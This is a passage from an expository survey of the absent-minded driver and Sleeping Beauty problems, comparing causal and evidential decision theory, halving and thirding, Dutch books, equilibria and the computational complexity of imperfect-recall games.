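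The blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* shows the same effect in a simpler version, where home is worth 1 and the other two outcomes are worth 0. The best plan is to toss a fair coin at each intersection, which is worth 1/4. A causal halfer who expects to toss the coin calculates that continuing for certain would be worth 1/2. But once he decides to do that, he expects to end up at the motel, and every other choice looks better. Randomising usually removes this kind of instability, but it doesn't here, because whatever he expects to do, his best response is either to continue for certain or to exit for certain.

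| Choice | Beliefs | p | Payoff judged from the bar | How this p looks on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 | As good as any other p |
| Evidential | Halving | 2/3 | 1.33 | Better than any other p |
| Evidential | Thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 | Better than any other p |
| Causal | Halving | 0.74 | 1.32 | Worse than exiting or continuing for certain |

The evidential halfer and the causal thirder can both arrive at continuing with probability 2/3, but the evidential halfer prefers it to the alternatives, while the causal thirder is indifferent once he expects it of himself. If he has no coin, the evidential halfer compares exiting everywhere, worth 0, with continuing everywhere, worth 1, and keeps to the plan he made in the bar. The causal thirder without a coin still wants to exit.

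### Problems with one or several information sets

Tewolde and colleagues call the general forms of the two rules *generalised thirding* and *generalised double halving*. Generalised double halving assigns probabilities to whole courses of events. It gives probability zero to those that never reach the information set, and divides the prior probability of each remaining one by the probability of reaching the set at least once.

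This makes the agent a double halfer. If the driver sees a sign marking the first intersection, he goes back to the probabilities he had in the bar, because every trip passes that sign.

Evidential choice works well with generalised double halving because an agent's behaviour at an information set cannot affect whether he reaches it for the first time. He therefore divides by the same probability, that of reaching it at least once, whichever act he considers there, and ranks his options as he would have in advance. A thirder divides by the expected number of visits, which changes with his choice, so an evidential thirder does not choose 2/3.

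If a problem has only one information set, as the driver's does, an evidential agent who uses generalised double halving is therefore content with the planning-optimal policies and no others. A causal agent who uses generalised thirding is content with every planning-optimal policy, but may also be content with worse ones.

With several information sets, the evidential agent can also get stuck with a suboptimal policy. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses L, C or R at one set and X or Y at another. He gets 5 if he chooses L, returns to the first set, chooses R and then chooses X. He gets 1 for R followed by Y, and nothing for any other course. Suppose his policy is R and Y. If he keeps Y, he can do no better than R at the first set. If he keeps R, switching to X would earn him nothing. Choosing L and R with equal probability at the first set, and X at the second, would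 earn 5 × 1/4 = 1.25, but to find this policy he would have to change his behaviour at both sets together.

In general, every planning-optimal policy satisfies the evidential agent who uses generalised double halving, and every policy that satisfies that agent also satisfies the causal agent who uses generalised thirding. Neither converse holds. Tewolde and colleagues credit this ordering to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), who built on Piccione and Rubinstein's result for causal choice. Without absentmindedness the two combinations are equivalent, because an agent never visits an information set twice and so has no second act to hold fixed or change.

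The causal guarantee also requires that the agent be able to randomise. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that without randomisation this version of CDT works poorly even in much simpler problems.

### Bets against halfers

Some writers have tried to decide between the combinations by looking for losing bets that an agent would accept. Piccione and Rubinstein proposed one against halving. In their Example 5, an agent who always continues visits his information set once if chance goes left and twice if it goes right. On each visit, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if chance went left and costs him $1 if it went right. A halfer gives each direction probability 1/2, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But he makes the bet twice whenever chance goes right, so he wins $1.10 half the time and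 loses $2 half the time, for an average loss of 45 cents. A thirder expects to lose 30 cents on each bet and refuses.

Piccione and Rubinstein called this "a sort of 'money pump'", though the halfer comes out ahead half the time. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock found a version that makes the loss certain, which is called a *Dutch book*. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives the numbers. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that returns 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, she pays 10 for a ticket that returns 20 if it landed heads. A halfer considers every ticket fairly priced, and a small change in the prices would make her eager to buy. After heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and after tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall in either case.

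An evidential halfer avoids a sure loss from these bets the same way the driver avoided one from Milano and Perea's, by counting her loss after tails twice. Draper and Pust pointed this out in 2008 and devised other bets, in which Beauty is first told that it is Monday. These guarantee a loss for both causal and evidential halfers if their confidence in heads then rises to 2/3, but not for double halfers, whose confidence stays at 1/2.

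Suppose a course of events has prior probability P and includes N wakings, and Beauty gains X each time she accepts a bet. A plan of always accepting gains NX in that course, which adds PNX to her expected payoff. Causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe because they also value the gain in proportion to PNX. A causal thirder gives the course a weight proportional to PN and counts a single gain of X, while an evidential halfer gives it weight P and counts a gain of NX. A causal halfer leaves N out and gets PX, and an evidential thirder includes N twice and gets a value proportional to PN²X.

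The philosopher R. A. Briggs used this equivalence in 2010 to prove that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books, and gave a Dutch book against evidential thirders. Conitzer writes that, from a causal thirder's point of view, the evidential halfer makes two mistakes that cancel out.

Conitzer gives a game in which the causal halfer and the causal thirder choose differently, and a variant in which the evidential thirder chooses the option with the lower expected total, as judged before the experiment. Beauty goes through the usual experiment but chooses Left or Right at each waking. Right pays 2 at each tails waking, and Left pays 3 at the heads waking. In the variant, Left pays 5 instead. The table shows the value each agent assigns to each choice when she wakes.

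| | Left pays 3 | Left pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | Right (2 against 3/2) | Left (5/2 against 2) |
| Causal thirder | Right (4/3 against 1) | Left (5/3 against 4/3) |
| Evidential halfer | Right (2 against 3/2) | Left (5/2 against 2) |
| Causal halfer | Left (3/2 against 1) | Left (5/2 against 1) |
| Evidential thirder | Right (8/3 against 1) | Right (8/3 against 5/3) |

Both games are *additive*, meaning that Beauty's acts do not affect her later wakings and each act adds its own amount to the total. Conitzer proved that a causal thirder follows the best plan in such games, even if different wakings look different to her. This is because each waking contributes to the planned payoff in proportion to the probability of the coin result that produces it, and a thirder's beliefs weight the wakings within an information set in the same proportion. She is also safe from Dutch books in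 these games, because she follows the best plan, and a plan that guarantees a loss is worse than refusing every bet.

### Bets against evidential agents

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking, but Conitzer's Dutch book does not. Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and two fair coins decide the colour of her room. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket that returns 42 if the second coin lands on grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, and only then, she can pay 24 for a ticket that returns 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

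Everyone should accept the first ticket, which is worth 21. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. Thirders and halfers agree that each possibility has probability 1/3, so the second coin landed on "opposite" with probability 2/3. A causal agent values the second ticket at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24.

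An evidential agent reasons that if she buys in a white room, she would also buy in a black one, because the two situations are exactly symmetrical. By her reckoning, she has a 2/3 probability of gaining 18 from two tickets and a 1/3 probability of losing 24 on one. Her expected gain is 4, so she buys. But counting the first ticket, she loses 2 overall in every case. If the second coin landed on grey, she gains 22 on the first ticket and loses 24 on the second. If it landed on "opposite", she loses 20 on the first ticket and gains 9 on each of the other two.

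Her calculation counts the black rooms where buying pays and leaves out those where it doesn't. Buying in a black room loses money only when the other room is grey, and the white room in front of her has ruled that out.

Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in black rooms. Conitzer finds this implausible. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we have a reason to think the side matters. The bets still work if Beauty is only 99 per cent confident that the colour makes no difference. Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who reason alike and share a bank account, one waking in the white rooms and the other in the black, and they lose in the same way.

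The evidential agent of Tewolde and colleagues adopts the solution that Conitzer rejects. By definition, when she considers a new act at one information set, she assumes that her behaviour at every other set stays the same. Her guarantee therefore depends on this assumption, which is hard to defend if her acts count as evidence at all. The difficulty doesn't arise in the driver's problem, because he has only one information set. But if the two intersections had coloured signs that told him nothing about where he was, an evidential driver would have to explain why his choice at a red sign is evidence about what he would do at another red sign but not at a blue one.

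### What a sure loss shows

A Dutch book proves little if it depends on information that the agent lacks. Hitchcock illustrated this with bets against a Beauty who is a thirder. On Sunday, she pays 15 for a ticket that returns 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for one that returns 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but only if the bookmaker doesn't offer the second ticket on Tuesday too. If she knew that he offered it only on Monday, she could infer the day from the offer, return to a probability of 1/2 for tails and refuse the ticket. Hitchcock's other Dutch book and Conitzer's work even if Beauty knows the whole scheme in advance, and in both the bookmaker could go to sleep and forget along with her.

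Even a fair Dutch book is evidence only against a combination of beliefs and a decision theory, so the agent can give up either. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) keeps the halfer position and rejects CDT as unsuitable for Beauty's problem. Conitzer's coloured rooms example is more informative because thirders and halfers have the same beliefs there, so the loss must come from how the evidential agent chooses. Conitzer accepts that she might keep EDT for cases where her act is evidence about a brain lesion or a demon's prediction, which his bets do not cover.

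One can also deny that the loss shows a fault. According to *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, exploiting an agent does not always expose an inconsistency in how she values her options, as a Dutch book should. In one of its cases, an agent who avoided the exploitable choice would have faced an expected loss of $15.

Payoffs are a still weaker guide to belief when the payoff of one act depends on the agent's other acts. In 2013 James Shaw designed a game in which a thirder seems to do worse than a halfer. After heads, Beauty wakes once, and Left pays $400 and Right $200. After tails, she wakes four times. She then gets $100 in total if she presses Left every day and $200 if she presses Right every day. If she presses both, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right. Suppose a causal thirder assumes that she presses the same button on all the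 other days. Whichever button that is, she calculates that Right is better by $20. She therefore presses Right throughout and gets $200, although always pressing Left would average $250. But Shaw's game forbids randomising, which puts Beauty in the same position as the driver without a coin. If she could press Left with probability 0.91 at each waking, she would average about $252, so the thirder is correct that occasionally pressing Right would pay more than always pressing Left.

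Conitzer replies to Shaw with a game in which a plainly false belief earns more than the true one. Beauty wakes three times however a coin lands. With probability 99 per cent it lands heads, and she then gets $200 for never pressing Right, $300 for pressing it once, nothing for pressing it twice and $100 for pressing it three times. If it lands tails, she gets $100 for each press of Left. Again she assumes that she presses the same button on both other days. If she has the right beliefs, she reasons that pressing Right today will probably gain her $100, whichever button she presses on the other days, so she presses Right every time and averages $99. If she mixed up the two probabilities and thought tails 99 per cent likely, she would press Left every time and average $201, though her mistake would clearly not be rational.

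Additive games remove this interaction, and there the evidence does favour thirding for anyone who accepts CDT. Conitzer still doesn't regard the question as settled, because a halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake she should maximise her expected payoff by her present beliefs, even if this conflicts with the best plan. Conitzer also imagines a Beauty who gets chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the present moment, which connects belief and action more directly. She has no reason to think about her other wakings, but he doubts that we could learn much more from such a restricted case than from the original puzzle.

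In Schwarz's *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, the choice between the two rules depends on whether rationality places genuine constraints on how beliefs may change over time, not on bets. If it does, Schwarz considers halving the most plausible answer, and if it does not, thirding follows. For the driver, the question is whether at an intersection he must still use the probabilities he gave to whole trips when he was in the bar, or should work out his beliefs afresh from what he knows there.

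## When a CDT equilibrium is not the best plan

A causal thirder never has a reason to abandon the best plan, but he may also have no reason to abandon a much worse one. The forum post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* shows the same for agents who act only on their current observations. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is a rule for self-locating beliefs that amounts to thirding here. The driver's usual payoffs don't show that he can get stuck on a worse plan, because continuing with probability 2/3 is both his best plan and his only CDT equilibrium.

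### Expecting to exit

A comment on *CDT EDT UDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, changes the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. The driver's planning payoff is now

(1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p².

The curve's slope is 4p − 1, so it falls until p = 1/4 and then rises. The best plan is to continue every time, which is worth 2.

On the road, the driver expects to continue at the other intersection with probability q. Exiting now gives him 1 if he is at the first intersection and 0 if he is at the second. Continuing gives him 2q on average if he is at the first and 2 if he is at the second. Under thirding, exiting is worth 1/(1+q) and continuing is worth 4q/(1+q), so he prefers to continue if q is above 1/4 and to exit if it is below.

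| Expected of himself elsewhere, q | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Worth of the policy p = q, judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

There are three equilibria: always continuing, always exiting, and continuing with probability 1/4.

A driver who expects to exit at every intersection is certain that he is at the first one. If he continued, he would exit at the second and get 0. Exiting now gives him 1, so he exits. He may know that a driver who always continued would get 2, but he takes himself to control only a single act, which cannot bring that about. His beliefs are also correct, since he is at the first intersection and would exit at the second. The comment's author considers it crazy that a theory of choice should allow this.

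At p = 1/4 he follows the worst policy available, yet each act looks as good as the other. If he raised p to 0.35, he would earn 895 over 1,000 trips instead of 875. The separate effects of the change at the two intersections cancel out, and he gains only because continuing more often at one makes continuing at the other more worthwhile. A causal driver misses this gain because he considers changing one act while the other stays the same.

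The loss has no upper limit. If passing both intersections were worth 1,000 instead of 2, always exiting would still be an equilibrium and would still yield only 1. The driver would abandon it more readily, though, because he would prefer to continue if he thought he had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of continuing at the other intersection.

If the driver could choose p for the rest of the trip, he would leave this equilibrium at once, because he would see from the first intersection that continuing twice gives a payoff of 2. With the usual payoffs, however, being able to choose p this way led him away from the best plan.

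Some bad equilibria exist only because exiting and continuing are tied. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example in which the driver passes up to three intersections and gets 6 for leaving at the third, and nothing otherwise. If he expects to exit at every intersection, continuing at the first would only take him to the second exit, which is also worth nothing, so he has no reason to change. An evidential driver would abandon this policy, because tossing a fair coin at every intersection is worth 6 × 1/8 = 0.75. A causal driver would also abandon it if he had the slightest doubt that he would exit at the other intersections, but with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a slight doubt would not change his decision to exit.

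### A worse policy that looks better on the road

Aumann, Hart and Perry had an example of their own with several equilibria, which dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, discusses. There are three intersections that look alike. The exits pay 7, 0 and 22 in order, and passing all three pays 2. The planning payoff is

7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³,

and the equilibria are p = 0, p = 7/30 and p = 1/2. Judged from the start, they are worth 7, about 6.31 and 6.5, so the best plan is always to exit.

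Once on the road, a thirder who continues with probability 1/2 assigns probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to being at the first, second and third intersections. His policy is worth 6.5 at the first, 6 at the second and 12 at the third, so its average value is 50/7, or about 7.14. Always exiting is still worth 7. If he can keep to either policy, why shouldn't he continue with probability 1/2, which looks better?

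According to dadadarren, Aumann and colleagues answered that a player cannot choose among equilibria by himself. Custom may settle which equilibrium several people play, but an absent-minded driver can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage, where always exiting is best. dadadarren finds this answer ad hoc, since even separate people might well settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoff for them, and concludes that it is invalid to assign probabilities to being at one intersection or another.

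That conclusion goes further than the example requires. Over 800 trips, the driver earns 5,600 by always exiting and 5,200 by continuing with probability 1/2. The figure of 50/7 is an average over his 1,400 visits to intersections, and each trip that pays 22 enters that average three times. The 0.53 answer came from the same kind of repeated counting, with trips counted twice. A thirder can use per-visit averages to compare two acts on a single visit, but not to compare two policies that lead to different numbers of visits. He can therefore keep his probabilities without using them to rank the equilibria.

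Another of dadadarren's complaints is harder to answer. If the planning payoff always decides which equilibrium the driver should follow, the calculation on the road plays no part in the choice. He can use it to confirm that he has no reason to leave a policy he has already found, but not to decide which policy to look for.

### Stuck without absentmindedness

An agent can get stuck at a bad equilibrium without returning to the same information set. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3, the agent chooses left or right, forgets which he chose, and then chooses again. In the version in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, he gets 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice and 0 otherwise.

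The best plan is to go right twice, but going left twice is also an equilibrium. If he expects to go left both times, then going right at the first choice would be followed by going left, for a payoff of 0, so he goes left. At the second choice, he assumes that he went left before, so he goes left again and gets 1. In a third equilibrium, he goes right with probability 1/3 at each choice, which is worth only 2/3.

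Piccione and Rubinstein contrast this with perfect recall, where a policy is optimal if the agent cannot improve it by changing his act at any single information set he might reach. An agent who remembered going right would go right again. Because he would know this in advance, he would also go right the first time. The forgetful agent cannot make his second act depend on his first, so he would have to change both at once.

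Evidential choice doesn't help the agent in Example 3, because he visits each information set only once, and evidential and causal choice agree where there is no absentmindedness. The evidential driver avoided always exiting because he took his act at one intersection as evidence of his act at the other. A broader form of EDT could treat going right at one choice as evidence of going right at the other, but it would risk the sure loss that Beauty suffered in Conitzer's coloured rooms.

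EDT therefore has an advantage only within a single information set. Across two sets, an evidential agent can lose as much as a causal one, because going left twice remains an equilibrium however high the payoff for going right twice.

### No equilibrium without a coin

With the usual payoffs of 0, 4 and 1 and no way to randomise, the driver's best plan is to always continue. But whichever act he expects of himself, the other looks better, so neither always continuing nor always exiting is a CDT equilibrium.

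Allowing randomisation restores an equilibrium. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) generalises Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to several players and proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, however, banning randomisation removes only the worst policy and leaves always exiting and always continuing as equilibria. So a ban can remove a good equilibrium or a bad one, depending on the payoffs.

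Cooper and colleagues respond by allowing randomisation, partly because their version of CDT needs it and partly because agents often have a suitable randomising device. It is reasonable to study problems of that kind, but doing so leaves open what a driver without such a device should do.

### Why continue with probability 2/3?

Even if the driver has a coin, his calculation gives him no reason to use it. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, then exiting, continuing and every mixture of the two have the same expected payoff, 8/5. He could therefore break the tie by always continuing or always exiting. But since he reasons the same way at both intersections, he would then get 1 or 0 respectively, instead of an expected 4/3 from continuing with probability 2/3, and his expectation about himself would have been false.

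*Can we hybridize Absent-Minded Driver with Death in Damascus*, another Alignment Forum post, says that picking 2/3 when any other p looks equally good is "not that ad-hoc", because causal decision theorists have proposed a general rule of looking for a policy that remains acceptable once the agent expects to follow it. The wiki entry *Absentminded driver* is more sceptical, calling this only "allegedly" a general rule of rational choice. The rule does select 2/3, but it is an addition to the instruction to choose the act with the best causal consequences, and the driver would obey that instruction whatever he did.

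A small cost turns the driver's indifference into a conflict with the best plan. Suppose he pays 0.1 each time he uses his randomising device. The best plan is now to continue with probability 0.65, which is worth about 1.17 after costs and still beats always continuing. But at each intersection, whatever he expects to do elsewhere, either exiting or continuing would be at least as good as using the device even if it were free. Since not using it also saves him 0.1, he never wants to use it. Neither exiting everywhere nor continuing everywhere is an equilibrium, so there is none, just as when he had no coin.

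This does not contradict Piccione and Rubinstein's proof that best plans are equilibria, because the proof assumes that payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how he decides. An evidential halfer would pay for the device, because he compares using it everywhere with not using it anywhere.

### Death in Damascus

Philosophers know this kind of instability from a problem called Death in Damascus. Death, a very good predictor, has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will wait for you there. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Choosing either city is evidence that Death will be there, so you would do better to choose the other. The driver without a coin is in a similar position, except that nobody has predicted what he will do. His decision undermines itself because it is evidence about where he is.

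One of causal decision theorists' two main remedies is to require that a choice be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is certain of making it. Neither city is a ratifiable choice, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is ratifiable if Death cannot predict how it will land. For the driver, the ratifiable policies are the CDT equilibria, and Cooper and colleagues describe their own version of CDT as ratificationist.

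The other remedy is an account of how the agent might reach such a choice. *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* imagines someone who is 60 per cent confident that he will go to Aleppo. He should then think that Death is more likely to be there, which is a reason to stay, so he becomes less confident that he will go. At 50 per cent he has no more reason to go than to stay, and his deliberation ends. If he has a coin with the right bias, he can toss it to decide.

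Suppose the driver starts with even odds on each act and gradually moves towards whichever looks better. The table compares the two remedies, assuming thirding in the driver's problems.

| Problem | Best plan | Ratifiable policies | Where deliberation settles from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual payoffs, with a coin | p = 2/3 | p = 2/3 | p = 2/3 |
| Usual payoffs, no coin | Always continue | None | 2/3 confident of continuing |
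| Payoffs 1, 0 and 2 | Always continue | p = 0, 1/4 and 1 | Always continue |
| Three exits (7, 0, 22, then 2) | Always exit | p = 0, 7/30 and 1/2 | p = 1/2 |
| Example 3 | Right twice | Right twice, left twice, or right with probability 1/3 each time | Right twice |

Ratifiability gives the right answer only in the first row. In the second row it rules out every policy, and in the others it allows bad policies as well as the best one.

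With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, deliberation leads the driver away from the worst policy, p = 1/4, unless he starts out expecting to follow it. He ends up always continuing if he starts above 1/4, but if he starts below it, perhaps because he has a habit of exiting, deliberation reinforces the habit until he always exits.

Starting from even odds leads to the best plan in any problem with two intersections where the driver can randomize freely, unless always exiting and always continuing are equally good. With two intersections, the planning payoff is a parabola or a straight line. If it has a minimum between the two ends, the end further from the minimum is higher, and a driver who starts at even odds moves towards that end. With three intersections, starting from even odds can fail. In Aumann, Hart and Perry's example, a driver who starts at p = 1/2 stays there, which is worth 6.5, while the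 best plan is worth 7. He would reach the best plan only if he started with p below 7/30.

Without a coin, deliberation can give the driver a stable belief about what he will do, but it doesn't settle what he does. Suppose he is 2/3 confident that he will continue at both intersections and 1/3 confident that he will exit. In three typical trips, he would continue throughout on two and exit at once on the third, which makes five visits to an intersection. Exiting would take him home on two of these visits, so it is worth 8/5. Continuing would lead to the motel on four visits and home on one, so it is also worth 8/5. His belief is therefore stable, but he still has to act. If he does the same thing at both intersections, as he expects, he averages 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, which is less than the 1 he would get by always continuing. If whatever determined his choice worked independently at each intersection,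 it would amount to a coin, which the example assumes he doesn't have.

Resting at a stable point can also lose an agent money in Death in Damascus. In *Can we hybridize Absent-Minded Driver with Death in Damascus*, Death can predict even random choices, and the traveller can buy a $1 ticket that pays $10 if he survives. At the stable point, a causal agent thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of surviving in either city, so he buys the ticket. Once he has chosen a city, he knows that he will die, and will sell the ticket back for a cent. The post suggests that the absent-minded driver, whose choices nobody predicts, probably cannot be exploited in this way.

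The driver's figures support this suspicion, at least for bets on how a single act will turn out. If he makes 900 trips and continues with probability 2/3, then on average he exits on 500 of his 1,500 visits. Of these exits, 200 take him home, so the average payoff from exiting is 8/5. He continues on the other 1,000 visits, which lead home 200 times and to the motel 800 times, so the average payoff from continuing is also 8/5. Both acts turn out as well as he expected, whereas the traveller never survives despite expecting to survive half the time.

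## How hard the best policy is to find, and games with several forgetful players

In Aumann, Hart and Perry's example with three exits, a driver who starts deliberating at even odds never reaches the best plan. A planner in the bar could look at the whole payoff curve and pick its highest point. This is easy with a single probability p but becomes very hard as the number of information sets and acts grows.

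### From a tree to a polynomial

Tewolde and colleagues describe how to turn any problem with one forgetful agent into a polynomial. Its variables are the probabilities that the agent chooses each act at each information set. Each end of the tree adds one term, which is the payoff there multiplied by the probabilities of all the acts and chance moves on the path to it. The probabilities of chance moves are fixed numbers. The agent has to make the polynomial as large as possible, while the probabilities at each information set stay non-negative and add up to 1.

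Polynomials can also be translated back into decision problems. In their 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues use the example 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of going left at one information set. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the agent visits the information set for x twice and the one for y once, and gets 4 if he goes left every time. If it picks the second, he visits the sets for x, y and z once each, and gets −6 if he goes left every time. Otherwise he gets nothing. Since each term comes up half the time, his expected payoff is the original polynomial. Planning for forgetful agents is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials of this kind.

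Each solution concept corresponds to a kind of optimum:

- A planning-optimal policy is a global maximum, the highest point anywhere.
- An evidential equilibrium (with double halving) is a point that is best in each block, where a block contains the variables of one information set. No change within a single block, however large, raises the payoff.
- A CDT equilibrium (with thirding) is a point that meets the first-order conditions, also called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions. At each information set, no act has a steeper slope than the acts the agent uses.

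The last match depends on the same link between slopes and causal values that makes every best plan a CDT equilibrium. At an information set the agent never reaches, all slopes are zero, so the condition holds automatically.

The driver with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2 shows how weak the first-order conditions are. His three CDT equilibria are the global maximum of his expected payoff at p = 1, a local maximum at p = 0 and the global minimum at p = 1/4. Only p = 1 is an evidential equilibrium, because he has a single block.

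With two blocks, an evidential agent can also settle on a policy that is not even a local maximum. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3, let a and b be the probabilities of going right at the first and second choice. The payoff is 2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). At a = b = 1/3, changing only one of the probabilities leaves the payoff the same, but raising both together increases it.

### How hard each kind of optimum is to find

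Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that finding the best policy is tractable for a single agent with perfect recall. With imperfect recall, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any policy reaches a given target payoff. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

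Tewolde and colleagues prove that this holds for trees of depth 3 with a single information set. Other kinds of forgetting are also enough to make planning hard. Without absentmindedness, the result still holds for trees of depth 4 with two acts at each information set, and for trees of depth 3 with three acts at each.

The exact target problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, meaning it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Problems in ∃ℝ ask whether there are real numbers that satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. It is unclear whether the target problem is also in NP, partly because the best policy may involve irrational numbers, which can't be written out in full. For example, suppose the driver passes up to three exits and gets 1 for leaving at the second or third and nothing otherwise. If he continues at each exit with probability p, his expected payoff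 is p − p³, which is highest at p = 1/√3.

If a small error is allowed, the target problem is NP-complete. It remains NP-complete when the allowed error is any fixed share of the payoff range below an eighth. For the trees of depth 3 with one information set, no single algorithm can achieve every chosen error in time polynomial in the problem's size and 1/error, unless NP = ZPP. ZPP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve without mistakes in polynomial time on average, and few theorists expect it to equal NP.

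Equilibria for a single agent always exist, so the task is to find one. Theorists classify such search problems by the argument that guarantees a solution:

- In PLS, a solution exists because a series of separate improving steps must come to an end.
- In PPAD, it exists because of a fixed-point theorem, which says that a certain kind of function leaves some point where it was.
- In CLS, it exists because gradual improvement of a smooth function on a bounded region must come to rest. CLS consists of exactly the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD.

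Theorists believe that all three classes contain problems that no polynomial-time method can solve, but no NP-hard problems. The table combines the 2023 results with those of *Imperfect-Recall Games*. In the third column, the permitted error may be exponentially small. In the fourth column, 1/error grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

| Task for one agent | Kind of optimum | Very small error | Moderate error |
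|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any policy reaches a target | Global maximum | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an evidential equilibrium, with a fixed limit on acts per information set | Best in each block | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | First-order conditions | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

Finding a CDT equilibrium is CLS-hard even for trees of depth 6 with two acts per information set, for trees of depth 6 without absentmindedness, and for trees of depth 5 with one information set and no chance moves. The 2023 paper proved that the problem is in CLS, but only for games where it is easy to compute a minimum for how often the agent visits any information set he reaches at all. *Imperfect-Recall Games* removes this condition by measuring an act's gain from the planning standpoint, so that an error at a rarely visited set counts for little.

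Without the limit on acts, no polynomial-time method can find an evidential equilibrium, even with moderate error, unless NP = ZPP. Checking a proposed evidential equilibrium is also harder than checking a CDT equilibrium, which only requires comparing the acts at each information set one by one. Checking an evidential equilibrium also means comparing every mixture of acts, and no simple general method for this is known.

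### A driver chased by a policeman

With more than one player, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only his own policy. Every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium, but Lambert and colleagues show that a game with an absent-minded driver may not.

The driver is fleeing a policeman, who must choose in advance where to wait. He waits at the first exit with probability w and otherwise on the highway beyond both exits. A camera at the second exit ensures that the driver is caught there. If he escapes, he gets 1 and the policeman gets −1, and otherwise both get 0. The driver can escape by leaving at the first exit while the policeman is on the highway, or by passing both exits while the policeman is at the first. His chance of escape is

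(1 − p)(1 − w) + p²w.

For any w above 0, this curve bends upwards as p varies, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. At w = 0, always exiting is best. But if the driver always exits, the policeman will wait at the first exit, and the driver would rather continue. If the driver always continues, the policeman will wait on the highway, and the driver would rather exit. So no pair of policies is stable. If the policeman sets w = 1/2, the driver escapes half the time by always exiting or always continuing. He escapes only 3/8 of the time by tossing a coin at each exit, because that sometimes takes him to the camera.

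Ordinary forgetting can have the same effect. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice and Bob play matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. Bob submits his move in advance and must confirm it on the day of the game, when he has forgotten what it was. He loses if his two moves disagree. Choosing heads both times and choosing tails both times can be equally good replies to Alice, but if Bob randomizes between heads and tails at each step, his moves may disagree. The usual proof that an equilibrium exists does not apply here, because it requires mixtures of best replies to be best replies too.

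One remedy is to let a player pick a whole policy at random before the game and remember it. The fleeing driver could toss a coin in the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing, and with w = 1/2 this gives a Nash equilibrium. The policeman can't predict which policy the driver will follow, and the driver never ends up at the camera. Tossing a coin this way didn't help in the original one-player problem. *Imperfect-Recall Games* excludes this remedy because it requires the player to remember the result of the toss.

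Without the coin in the bar, the driver can guarantee himself an escape chance of at most about 0.38, by continuing with probability 0.62, but the policeman cannot guarantee keeping that chance below 0.5. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, because a two-player zero-sum game has one only if these two figures are equal.

Deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. It lies in ∃∀ℝ, the class of problems that ask whether some real numbers satisfy polynomial conditions whatever values certain other numbers take. If small errors are allowed, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if any NP problem could be solved in a single step. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves the same results for evidential equilibria, which may also fail to exist. For example, the game between the driver and the policeman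 has no evidential equilibrium, because it has no Nash equilibrium and the two concepts coincide when each player has only one information set.

### One act at a time

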